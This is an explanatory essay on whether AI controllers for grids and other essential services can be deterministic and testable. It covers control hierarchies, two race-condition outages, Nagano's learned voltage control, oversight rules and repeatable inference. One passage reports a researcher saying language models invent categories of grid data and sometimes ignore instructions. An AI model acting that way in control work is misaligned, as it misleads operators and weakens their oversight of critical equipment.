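# Whether Autonomous Control of Essential Services Can Be Made Deterministic Enough, and What Trusting It Requires

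## What determinism means in the control of essential services

Electricity grids, waterworks, railways and similar services run on operational technology, the computers, sensors and actuators that control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, applies the term to any programmable system that detects or causes a change in the physical world. Engineers expect such systems to be deterministic, which in everyday use means roughly that the same situation brings the same response, on time and within known limits.

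Until recently, engineers wrote the rules for nearly all of these responses. Controllers that learn their rules from data can do better when conditions keep changing, but the standard objection is that they are not deterministic. This objection is hard to judge because a controller can be deterministic in one respect and not in another. The older automation is also less deterministic than its reputation suggests.

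### The control hierarchy and its time scales

Engineers usually picture a control system as a stack of levels. The Purdue model, which much of industry still accepts, numbers them from 0 to 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, use it in their joint guidance on artificial intelligence in operational technology. Level 0 holds the field devices, which are sensors that measure and actuators that move valves and switches. Level 1 holds local controllers. The best known is the programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Level 2 supervises a single process using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which gathers readings from many controllers, displays them and passes commands down. Level 3 does similar work for a whole site and keeps the historical records.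 Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

A power grid fits the scheme only loosely, because its control room oversees a region rather than a single site, but response still gets slower at higher levels. The figures below are typical and vary with the equipment and the country. Frequency is the rate at which the current alternates, 50 or 60 cycles a second, and it falls when demand exceeds generation.

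| Function | What it does | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Detects a short circuit and orders a breaker to open | 10 to 50 milliseconds, and about as long again for the breaker |
| Programmable controller | Completes one scan: inputs, program, outputs | 1 to 100 milliseconds |
| Local frequency control | Raises a generator's output when frequency drops | Starts within a few seconds, full effect in about 30 |
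| Central frequency control | Sends generators new targets from the control room | A signal every 2 to 10 seconds, full effect in minutes |
| Dispatch | Sets the planned output of each power station | Every 5 to 60 minutes |

An operator can't approve a relay's action in advance, because the damage would be done before the operator had read the request. The bottom of the control hierarchy therefore works in closed loop, meaning that the controller's output reaches the equipment without a person entering or approving it. Keeping a human in the loop, to enter or approve each action, is practical only when there are minutes to spare. Autonomy is already well established at the bottom of the hierarchy, and the newer proposal is to extend it upward to decisions that depend on many inputs at once and for which engineers find it hard to write a good rule beforehand.

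### Feedback loops, interlocks and safety systems

The basic unit of automatic control is the feedback loop. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with the target and opens the inlet valve in proportion to the shortfall, and a moment later the cycle repeats. The controller doesn't need a forecast of how much water the town will use, because any error shows up as a change in level and the next correction responds to it.

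The loop works alongside an interlock, which is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. In the waterworks, it might stop the inlet pump whenever the suction pipe runs dry, whatever the loop commands. There may also be a separate safety system against overflow, with its own level switch, logic and shut-off valve. If the main sensor sticks at half full, the loop keeps filling the tank, and an interlock that reads the same sensor does not stop it. The safety system still closes the valve because it uses its own level switch. Engineers grade such safety functions by safety integrity level, a class from 1 to 4 that limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

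Nuclear plant controls became harder to verify when they went digital. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), by Tim Roxey, a former security chief of the North American grid's reliability body, and a working group of equipment suppliers, describes how American reactors in the 1990s relied on analogue circuit boards that adjusted the flow of feed water and could shut down a reactor from full power without an operator. Engineers could test those boards exhaustively. The small computers that replaced them ran well over 20,000 lines of code. Some specialists regard 20,000 lines as the limit for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system model has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Plant owners offered the regulator performance testing instead of proof. For certain systems with extreme consequences, engineers also wrapped the complicated device in a simple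 logic device that they could test completely. A runtime gate, which checks each action of a learned controller before it reaches the equipment, applies the same idea.

### Learned controllers and language-model agents

A learned controller chooses actions using a rule fitted to data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. The rule is very often a neural network, a long formula containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the outputs are good enough. If the engineers then freeze the weights, the rule becomes a fixed calculation.

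Reinforcement learning is one way to tune the controller's weights. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the training program scores the results with a number, the reward, and shifts the weights towards actions that led to a higher total over time. A voltage controller might gain a point for every step within limits and lose a fraction of a point for every switching operation, because switching wears out equipment. Engineers don't have to supply the correct action for each situation, but training gives them no list of rules to inspect, only weights that scored well in the situations the simulator happened to produce.

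A large language model generates text in response to a request, and a language-model agent is software that turns that text into actions, such as looking up a record, running a program or sending a command. Developers usually build some randomness into the model, so the same request can produce different answers. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3 and language models in the business layers above. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

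### Four senses of determinism

Roxey and the suppliers try to settle the matter with a "bright line". They class machine learning as deterministic and accept it in closed loop even in the most critical applications. They class generative systems, which include language models, as non-deterministic and allow them in those applications only if a person makes the final decision. Their stated reason is that a generative system can act differently each time it is run on the same input.

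That difference is real, but they use the word to cover more than that. They also write that a machine-learning algorithm can keep adjusting itself with use, so its answer to a given reading may change from month to month. In one of their fictional scenarios, an operator relies on a forecast from a conventional machine-learning method to set a limit for a vehicle charging station. The forecast is wrong, the station draws more power than the local line can supply, and an area loses its electricity, though nothing in the scenario depends on randomness.

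It is clearer to split the term four ways:

- Repeatable output: identical inputs always give identical outputs.
- Bounded timing: every response arrives before a stated deadline.
- Bounded behaviour: for every allowed input, the action stays within stated limits.
- Fixed version: the controller in service is the one that engineers tested, until a controlled change replaces it.

An invented example shows how these come apart. A learned controller acts every 10 seconds to keep a regional network's voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 of its nominal value. If V is the present voltage, the next one is

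V + 0.02u + d

where u, between −1 and 1, is the change the controller commands and d is a disturbance of at most 0.002 either way.

Suppose the controller is a frozen neural network whose training and test data covered voltages from 0.97 to 1.03. The voltage reaches 1.045, and the network outputs +1. The next voltage is 1.065, give or take 0.002, well above the limit. The network will return +1 every time it receives that reading, on time and from exactly the version that passed its tests. But it lacks bounded behaviour if the stated limit is that no command may carry the voltage out of the band. A limit on the size of commands alone would have allowed +1, so the value of bounded behaviour depends on which limits are stated.

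A controller that acts at random can still keep the guarantee that the frozen network breaks. Suppose a controller picks its command at random, between −0.1 and +0.1, whenever the voltage lies between 0.97 and 1.03, and otherwise pushes back at full strength. In the middle range, the command and the disturbance each move the voltage by at most 0.002, so the next value lies between 0.966 and 1.034. From anywhere between 0.95 and 0.97, the full push adds 0.02, give or take 0.002 for the disturbance, so the next value lies between 0.968 and 0.992. The high side mirrors the low. A voltage that starts between 0.95 and 1.05 therefore never leaves that band. No utility would want this controller, because it wears out switches for no benefit.

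Timing can fail even when every command is correct for the reading that prompted it. Suppose the voltage is 0.96 and a congested communications link holds back all commands for 50 seconds. The controller reads 0.96 and commands +1. Ten seconds later the reading hasn't changed, so it commands +1 again, and it continues until it has sent five commands. When the link clears, all five take effect and the voltage, leaving disturbances aside, rises to 0.96 + 5 × 0.02 = 1.06.

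Suppose the utility lets the controller retrain every night on the day's data. A limiter keeps each command within a safe range for the current voltage, responses arrive on time, and on any one day the same reading produces the same command. But the controller has no fixed version, so by April the test results from March no longer describe the controller in service. Freezing the weights fixes this, but the controller then stays the same while the network around it changes.

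### Timing faults in rule-based automation

All of these gaps also occur in software that doesn't use machine learning. Conventional software that runs several processes at once can have a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process reaches a shared resource first. The same inputs can then produce different results because a difference of a few thousandths of a second changed the order of events. Race conditions caused two well-documented failures, 22 years apart.

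At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, the program stalled while processing one alarm, and incoming data filled its buffer and overflowed. No further alarms reached a screen or printer, and FirstEnergy had nothing in place to detect the failure.

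At 14:41 the main server failed and its programs moved automatically to a standby machine, where the alarm program remained stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Support staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen, and nobody checked with the operators. A high-voltage line had tripped at 15:05, and two more followed. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect their alarms. In the meantime, they discounted telephone calls from neighbouring companies that did not match their screens, which showed no new alarms. The blackout that followed affected 50 million people.

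GE Energy, the software's maker, took about eight weeks to find the cause, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). A coding error allowed two processes to write to one data structure at the same moment, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The window for the collision was only milliseconds long, and GE's engineers could reproduce it only by adding deliberate delays to the code. The product had run for more than three million hours at customers' sites without the fault appearing.

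The software fault was only one cause of the regional blackout. The lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, and most of the failings that NERC lists around the alarm fault were human. Support staff did not tell operators about the server failures, no one ran a full test after the restart, and operators had no wall display to fall back on. NERC then required FirstEnergy to take twenty corrective actions. One was to repair the alarm software, and others dealt with tree trimming, voltage limits, training, and a written procedure for telling operators when a critical function is lost.

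The second failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, in the Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what happened. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database service that programs find through an address record. An automated program called the Planner periodically writes a new plan for the addresses in this record. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect. Before it starts applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

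That night, unusual delays slowed one Enactor as it worked through its list. Meanwhile, the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting much older plans. At that moment the slow Enactor reached the main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct when made but was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now active, and left the address record empty. The automation could not repair the resulting state, so engineers had to correct it by hand. They restored the address information by 2:25 in the morning, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours in total.

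Part of the delay occurred because other automated systems faced conditions they were not designed for. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one. After the database came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out, and each failure queued more work. The system stopped making progress, and there was no established procedure for recovering it. Later, health checks began to fail on healthy equipment whose network settings had not yet arrived, and the software took that equipment out of service until engineers turned off automatic removal. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

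Of the four senses of determinism, both systems had a fixed version, but this did not prevent the failures because the fault was in that version. Neither system's output was repeatable when it depended on timing. FirstEnergy's alarms had no enforced deadline, so a missing alarm looked the same as normal operation. As in the invented example of the voltage controller with the congested link, the AWS software computed a step that was right at the time but wrong when it took effect. Redundancy helped less than one would hope in both cases. FirstEnergy's standby server received the stalled program along with everything else, and the race at AWS could happen only with more than one Enactor.

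GE's Mike Unum told The Register that more testing might not have revealed the alarm fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed makers of critical systems for ignoring a large body of research on building robust software. These positions are compatible, because careful design can reasonably aim to prevent a fault with a window of milliseconds even though testing is unlikely to catch it. Proving the whole program correct would hardly have been feasible, since GE's alarm routine had about a million lines of code, roughly fifty times the limit that Roxey and the suppliers mention.

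The fair comparison for a learned controller is therefore the automation and operators already in place, not a perfect machine. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed several times, in other ways, before the August 2003 blackout. On the day of the blackout, the company's operators never consulted the calculation that would have warned them what losing one more line would do.

This does not automatically favour learned controllers. Three million hours without a particular fault is a long record, and few of them have a comparable one. After the failures, GE found the coding error and sent a patch to more than 100 utilities, and AWS identified the check that had gone stale. When a neural network wrongly returns +1 at a voltage of 1.045, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the difficulty of diagnosing and correcting such errors among the main risks of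 using these models in operational technology. Retraining may remove the error, but it may also change the output at another voltage that nobody retests.

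## Deciding which control functions to hand over

Utilities turn to learned controllers when conditions change faster than engineers can revise the settings. Voltage control in the Nagano region of central Japan is a well-documented case. Large power plants send electricity through the region over long lines. *PV導入拡大に対するAIを活用した系統制御方式の検討* (Banno, Takano and colleagues, 2019), a simulation study of AI-based grid control, describes a corridor of about 300 kilometres where voltage was already hard to keep stable. The researchers expected the growth of solar power to produce situations the existing control system could not handle.

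### Voltage control in Nagano

Grid operators control voltage mainly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the network and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators and compensation devices, such as banks of capacitors and reactors, can do either. Operators can also change a transformer's tap, which sets the ratio between its input and output voltage.

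Chubu Electric Power Grid, which runs the Nagano network, used to hold its generators to voltage settings that engineers had calculated in advance for the most severe conditions. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) explains that this limited how much the generators could help control voltage, so the compensation devices and taps did most of the adjusting. Solar power then made the voltage swing more in ordinary operation, so the devices switched more often and the company expected much higher maintenance costs. Using the generators more flexibly would have reduced the switching, but operators found it hard to work out the right values in real time.

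The company's new method has been in service since 16 May 2023. Offline, a program uses one year of grid records to calculate the best settings for the generators, compensation devices and taps. These results are used to train AI models. Online, a trained model receives live readings and outputs the settings, while operators still run the voltage control. Fukuzawa and colleagues report that operators achieve optimal control "with the assistance of AI", which could mean either that the model recommends settings on a screen or that its settings are applied automatically in a closed loop.

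This model is easier to check than most learned controllers because it imitates a calculation. Engineers can run the original optimisation for any situation and compare the two answers. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no reference answer to compare against. It is unclear why the company needed a learned model, since grid engineers have had methods for recalculating voltage targets from live conditions for about twenty years. The usual advantage of a trained model is speed, because it replaces a long search with a single pass of arithmetic.

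Mistakes in voltage control can be serious. Chubu Electric Power Grid's *適正な系統電圧維持に向けた取り組みについて* (2025), a presentation on keeping grid voltage in range, warns that high voltage can make protective devices disconnect generators one after another and can damage equipment. Over five years, three of Japan's regional grid companies briefly had voltages above the highest level assumed in insulation design. Operators can lower the voltage by taking lines out of service, but this restricts how they can run the rest of the grid.

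The invented voltage controller does a much simpler version of the same job. Its single command, u, stands for the combined effect of all the generators, compensation devices and taps. Suppose its owner, like Chubu, wants to spare the equipment unnecessary switching.

### The suppliers' bright line

Published rules differ on whether such a controller may act alone, largely because they classify cases by different criteria. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the briefing by Roxey and the working group of suppliers, classifies them by type of AI. The International Society of Automation, a professional body, hosted the group but has not adopted the briefing as its official position.

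The suppliers rank applications at three levels of criticality. The highest level covers systems whose failure could have extreme consequences, such as the safety-related controls of a nuclear plant or grid systems whose misuse could set off a cascading outage. At this level, generative AI may only advise a human "command broker", while machine learning may act alone. At the middle level, generative AI may propose specific actions for the operator to choose from, and machine learning may act alone. At the lowest level, generative AI may take limited actions by itself, and machine learning has full autonomy.

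The suppliers divide their testing requirements the same way. They hold that formal methods do not apply to generative AI, and they require extensive testing of it at every level. For machine learning, they treat testability as part of normal quality assurance. At the upper two levels, they want both types red-teamed, with testers imitating an attacker.

The scheme is less clear than its name suggests. The suppliers' table places the bright line between the highest and middle levels, but generative AI may act alone only at the lowest. Elsewhere in the briefing, the suppliers recommend restricting any AI that supports or controls safety-related nuclear applications, with no exemption for machine learning. A regulator who adopted that recommendation would forbid some uses the table permits.

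A more basic problem is that the line relies on repeatable output, which does not guarantee that a controller can be checked. The invented controller takes one voltage reading. If the meter reports in steps of 0.001, there are 101 possible readings from 0.95 to 1.05, and an engineer can try every one. A controller that takes 50 such readings from across a network has 101⁵⁰ possible combinations of inputs, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰ and too many to test exhaustively, even if its output is perfectly repeatable.

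Engineers can also make a language model repeatable. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the software always takes the most probable word instead, and the engineers also control how the hardware does the arithmetic, the same request produces the same text. The model would then count as deterministic, but this would not correct its mistakes.

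The suppliers' own reasoning supports a different criterion, which is how complex and testable the software is. They consider complex software dangerous because an input can take many paths through it, some of which may end in undesirable behaviour. They write that generative AI is too complex for present methods of assessment, whereas "semi-formal methods" can mostly verify machine learning. But complexity and testability do not depend only on the type of AI. Machine learning includes frozen networks with five inputs, which may well be open to thorough checking, and networks with millions of weights that read camera images, which are not.

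In the suppliers' defence, a rule has to be easy to apply, and a regulator can usually find out whether a product contains a language model. Under a standard of "testable enough", the regulator could end up arguing with every vendor. Type is also a reasonable proxy for testability. An industrial learned controller typically takes a fixed list of measurements and returns a few numbers. Engineers can cap those numbers and test the controller over millions of simulated runs. A language model accepts any text and can return any text, and often nobody can define the correct answer beforehand.

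This defence supports banning autonomous language models much better than it supports permitting machine learning. A utility loses some convenience if the proxy wrongly excludes a language model from a critical control loop, but wrongly admitting a neural network to a reactor's safety system puts the mistake where it could do the most harm. The ban is worth keeping, but machine learning should have to qualify separately for each function in a critical system.

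### Rules based on human oversight and on the task

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, including the FBI and the British and German cyber security agencies, are stricter about machine learning than the suppliers are. They advise against using language models for safety decisions and tell owners to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop. They cite safety and the risk that an AI system will respond too slowly for the equipment. They add that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

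Latency is an odd reason to add a person, because people are slower than almost any model. An operator who had to approve each of the invented controller's 360 commands an hour would have time for nothing else. For functions this fast, the agencies' other suggestion of setting intervention points is more practical. A person would intervene when, for example, a reading reaches a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading.

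The agencies also want owners to consider whether an established technology meets the need before they turn to AI, and to keep a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They illustrate the assessment with a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk they list is replacing equipment too early. A real assessment should also list the risk that the system misses a failure, which could cost far more.

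In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) base the degree of AI autonomy on the task. They would let AI act without routine human involvement where people are too slow, as in balancing electrical load within milliseconds, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. During steady operation, they want a supervisor who can interrupt the AI. When operators restore service after a failure, they want a person to approve each high-consequence action. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits within which the AI works. The same system may move between these arrangements as conditions change.

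Their argument is conceptual, and they report no trials. They observe that AI systems handle the kinds of variation found in their training data but may fail to act, repeat old responses or behave erratically in an emergency unlike any before. This concern applies to a voltage model trained on one year of records, which would include many sunny afternoons but perhaps no occasion when the region lost two major lines at once. Giving the model autonomy could be justified on an ordinary day but not after such a failure, and the suppliers' scheme has no way to express this distinction.

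### What language models do in control rooms now

Control rooms mostly use language models to read, search and summarise. The California ISO has gone further than most. It runs most of California's grid and, as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, watches over the security of a grid shared by many utilities. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports what the California ISO told an engineering conference about its system for reviewing outages. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the California ISO.

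Power companies must ask permission before they take equipment out of service. The California ISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generating equipment and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend roughly 40 hours reviewing each day's outages. Several software agents now help prepare these reviews. One works overnight on the next day's requests, checking the modelling and market effects and comparing each request with past outages. It processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts.

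Some agents start work on their own when an event triggers them, but they produce reports and alerts. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. This fits the suppliers' scheme. It also leaves time for correction, because a reviewer can catch a mistake in an overnight report before anyone switches off a power line.

The published results concern speed. Khuhro does not report how often the agents miss a problem, which matters most if reviewers come to read only the requests the software flags. When the conference audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI with classical methods and described human reviewers as a second line of defence. How well people perform that role is a separate question.

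On the same panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, said that language models make up categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. In the laboratory's design, agents call conventional power-flow software, which calculates how electricity would move through the network. Before recommending an action, an agent can rerun the standard analysis of whether the grid would survive losing more equipment. The language model may still propose a bad action, but conventional software might then detect it.

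The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, has built an assistant that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes a design that keeps operational data separate from the language model, with guardrails that "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented facts. A recent update lets the assistant suggest basic actions. The guardrails may well stop it from inventing an alarm, but a suggested action can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right.

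Poor records are a further obstacle. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that inconsistent and unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. Without that information, a utility could not investigate an accident properly, even if a person had approved the action.

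### A test for each function

A utility can settle most cases by asking four questions about the function, whatever type of AI a vendor offers:

- Does conventional control already suffice?
- What could a wrong action cause?
- How much time is there to correct it?
- Is there a safe fallback?

It makes sense to consider conventional control first, because if it works well enough, there is no need to look further. For the invented network, an engineer could write an adequate rule in a minute that does nothing while the voltage is between 0.97 and 1.03 and otherwise pushes back at full strength. Suppose the voltage starts within that range and drifts upwards. It moves by at most 0.002 per step, so it reaches at most 1.032 before the rule acts. The push then brings it down to between 1.008 and 1.014. From there it needs at least nine steps to pass 1.03 again, so the rule issues at most one command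 every 100 seconds.

A utility that only wants to keep the voltage within its band should install this rule. To justify its use, the learned controller has to do more, such as predicting that a passing cloud will bring the voltage down without any switching, or choosing a combination of devices that wears out more slowly. The utility should quantify that gain before it buys the controller, as the owner does in the agencies' fictional assessment.

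An estimate of the consequences should include failures to act, because a protection relay that does nothing during a short circuit can cause as much harm as one that disconnects a healthy line. The estimate should also cover every copy of the controller. If a utility installs the same learned controller in forty districts, a single flaw may affect all forty on the same hot afternoon, when the districts are least able to help one another.

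An operator has to notice the error, recognise it and take over in the time available. Suppose the invented controller sticks at +1 when the voltage is 1.00. After two commands the voltage is at most 1.044. The third command, issued 20 seconds after the first, takes it to at least 1.054. An operator who sees the first odd reading after 10 seconds has another 10 to diagnose the fault and switch the controller off. If the voltage starts above 1.028, there may be no time, because one wrong command and an unlucky disturbance can carry it past 1.05. Neither a person nor a device that reacts afterwards can prevent this, so something has to check the command before it reaches the equipment.

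A fallback is safe only if it works from the state in which it takes over. The handwritten rule in the invented network qualifies because it keeps the voltage within the band from any starting point between 0.95 and 1.05. In Nagano, the old settings would be a natural candidate because engineers calculated them for the worst conditions, although they cause more wear. A railway can often fall back on stopping the train. Operators restarting a grid after a blackout have no comparable fallback, because each step depends on equipment they have only just energised, and a mistake can shut it all down again.

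The utility can reasonably let the controller act in closed loop if a wrong action does little harm, or if a check and a safe fallback can take effect before the harm occurs. If there is no such fallback but there are minutes or hours to act, the AI can propose actions and a person can decide. If the harm is severe and there is neither time nor a fallback, the function should stay with conventional control that engineers can test fully, not go to a language model or a frozen neural network.

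By this test, the utility in the invented example can hand over part of the job. To reduce wear, the learned controller may choose among commands that leave the voltage where the handwritten rule can still recover it. Fixed logic, simple enough for engineers to test at all 101 readings, still determines which commands are acceptable.

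## Making the computation repeatable and on time

Once a utility has chosen a function to hand over to autonomous control, its engineers have to make the computation repeatable and ensure that it finishes on time. A neural network can give different outputs for the same input even when its weights are frozen. Most research on this problem concerns language models, where the effect is largest, but some of the causes also affect small networks.

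### Why the same model gives different outputs

The most familiar cause is deliberate sampling, in which the software picks a language model's next token (a word or part of a word) by a random draw, as it usually does. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero there is no randomness. Customers of hosted models can't always use this setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's accepts it without applying it. When the experimenter sent DeepSeek's R1 model the same problem twice at temperature zero, it reached the same answer with different working.

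Even without sampling, outputs can vary because of rounding. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the common double-precision format. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ would take 22 digits, so the 0.1 disappears:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The order of the additions therefore affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses this example and a larger one. In the larger one, the lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

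Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores and then combine the partial sums. Thinking Machines Lab found that when language models generate text, the order in which the partial sums are added almost never depends on which core finishes first. A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gets the same result to the last bit. A race between cores, similar to the race conditions at FirstEnergy and AWS, therefore does not explain why models' answers vary, although this was a common explanation.

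The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the GPU software divides up the sums in the quickest way for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone, two groups of cores share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each group handles whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The last digits can differ, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the time.

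A difference in the last digits does no harm when the output is a continuous quantity. If the invented controller's command u changes by a ten-millionth, the voltage changes by two billionths of its nominal value. The difference matters when the model chooses between options that score almost equally, such as raising a transformer tap or leaving it alone. A language model chooses between options at every token, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers one request at a time and then again on a shared server. Often the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first mismatch the two texts quickly diverged.

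Changing the hardware or software can also alter the rounding. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the record of a training run that outsiders can audit, notes that a computation may repeat exactly on one GPU but give a different result on another model of GPU. A provider may also replace the language model without notice. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) logged 200 calls to each of several hosted models on 1 September 2026. The providers did not disclose their default sampling settings, and Mistral's replies identified the model only as "mistral-large-latest", a label that the company can move to a new version. A utility that relied on such a label could not show that it was using a fixed version.

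### Repeatable language models and their cost

Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

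The lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines, or kernels, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 with an improved version, which is still about 60% longer than the standard software.

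The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34%. Gond and colleagues found that the slowdown could be larger. When only one of the 11 requests their server was handling at once needed repeatable output, the server had to use the slow kernels for the whole batch, and its throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

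Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and recomputes them in groups of fixed size before releasing them. If the two versions differ, it resumes from the last matching token. More than half of requests need no correction. The text is repeatable, but its arrival time still varies because each correction adds delay. CoRun instead pads every batch to the same size during generation, which lets the server keep most of the standard kernels. For a batch of 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds per token with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. They don't guarantee that CoRun's output will stay the same if the hardware or kernel version changes.

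Vendors' "deterministic" modes are less complete than the name implies. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of determinism for the whole system. With a fixed model and configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and random seed must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position both reach. They tested vLLM and SGLang by changing the batch size, splitting long prompts into pieces, having the server reprocess text it had generated earlier, and letting it reuse stored computations. On a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four vLLM and SGLang configurations advertised as repeatable failed some comparisons under every kind of change.

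Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and a machine-checked proof supports it, although the proof assumes the compiler is correct. They note that a system can satisfy the definition without ever finishing a request, or by giving the same wrong answer every time.

Integer arithmetic removes the rounding problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space the computer allots to it. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports byte-identical scores from a language model on two families of processor, ARM and x86-64. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports a similar result for networks on small ARM devices, which are closer to what a utility would install in a substation. But converting a network to integers changes it slightly.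 In the language-model test, the integer version's top-ranked token matched the original's at 509 of 512 positions. Engineers therefore have to run their acceptance tests on the converted network, which is the one that will control the equipment.

A small learned controller needs few of these measures. If it runs without sampling on a local device that handles one input at a time, and the processor and software stay fixed, it performs its additions in the same order every time, and meeting the deadline is often harder than making the results repeatable.

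### Worst-case execution time

In the nuclear industry, "deterministic" refers to timing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review Process for Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2016) applies the term to a system in which "the time delay between stimulus and response has a guaranteed maximum and minimum". A controller that picked its commands at random would therefore qualify if it always answered within 10 to 20 milliseconds, but a language-model server would not if heavy demand could delay its text indefinitely, even if that text were perfectly repeatable.

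The guaranteed maximum depends on the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on given hardware for any allowed input. A low average doesn't guarantee that every answer arrives on time. Suppose a controller answers 99 of every 100 readings in 0.1 seconds and the other in 15 seconds. Its average is about 0.25 seconds, well within a 10-second cycle. But with 8,640 cycles a day, about 86 answers a day arrive too late, and they probably cluster when the system is busiest.

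*Reviewing Real-Time Performance of Nuclear Reactor Safety Systems* (Preckshot 1993, NUREG/CR-6083), a report for the NRC, makes the same distinction between fast computing and real-time computing. In real-time software, a correct value that arrives after its deadline is a failure. The report recommends static timing analysis, in which engineers find the longest route through the code and add up the time for each instruction along it. This works only if the code has a longest route, so one analysis tool described in the report required a limit on every loop and banned routines that call themselves. The hardware also adds some variation. Two sets of measurements from 1991 found random delays of up to 7% and 15%, partly because the computers had to pause to refresh their memory. Timing can vary much more on modern processors, which keep recently used data in fast caches, so a utility would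 need to measure its own device.

Small neural networks suit this analysis because they do the same amount of arithmetic for every input. Many optimisation programs run until they converge, and Preckshot lists such calculations among those whose running time is hard to predict. A trained network like the one in Nagano may therefore be easier to keep on schedule than the optimisation it imitates. A language model has no built-in limit on its computation, because it keeps generating tokens until it produces one that ends the answer or reaches a cap.

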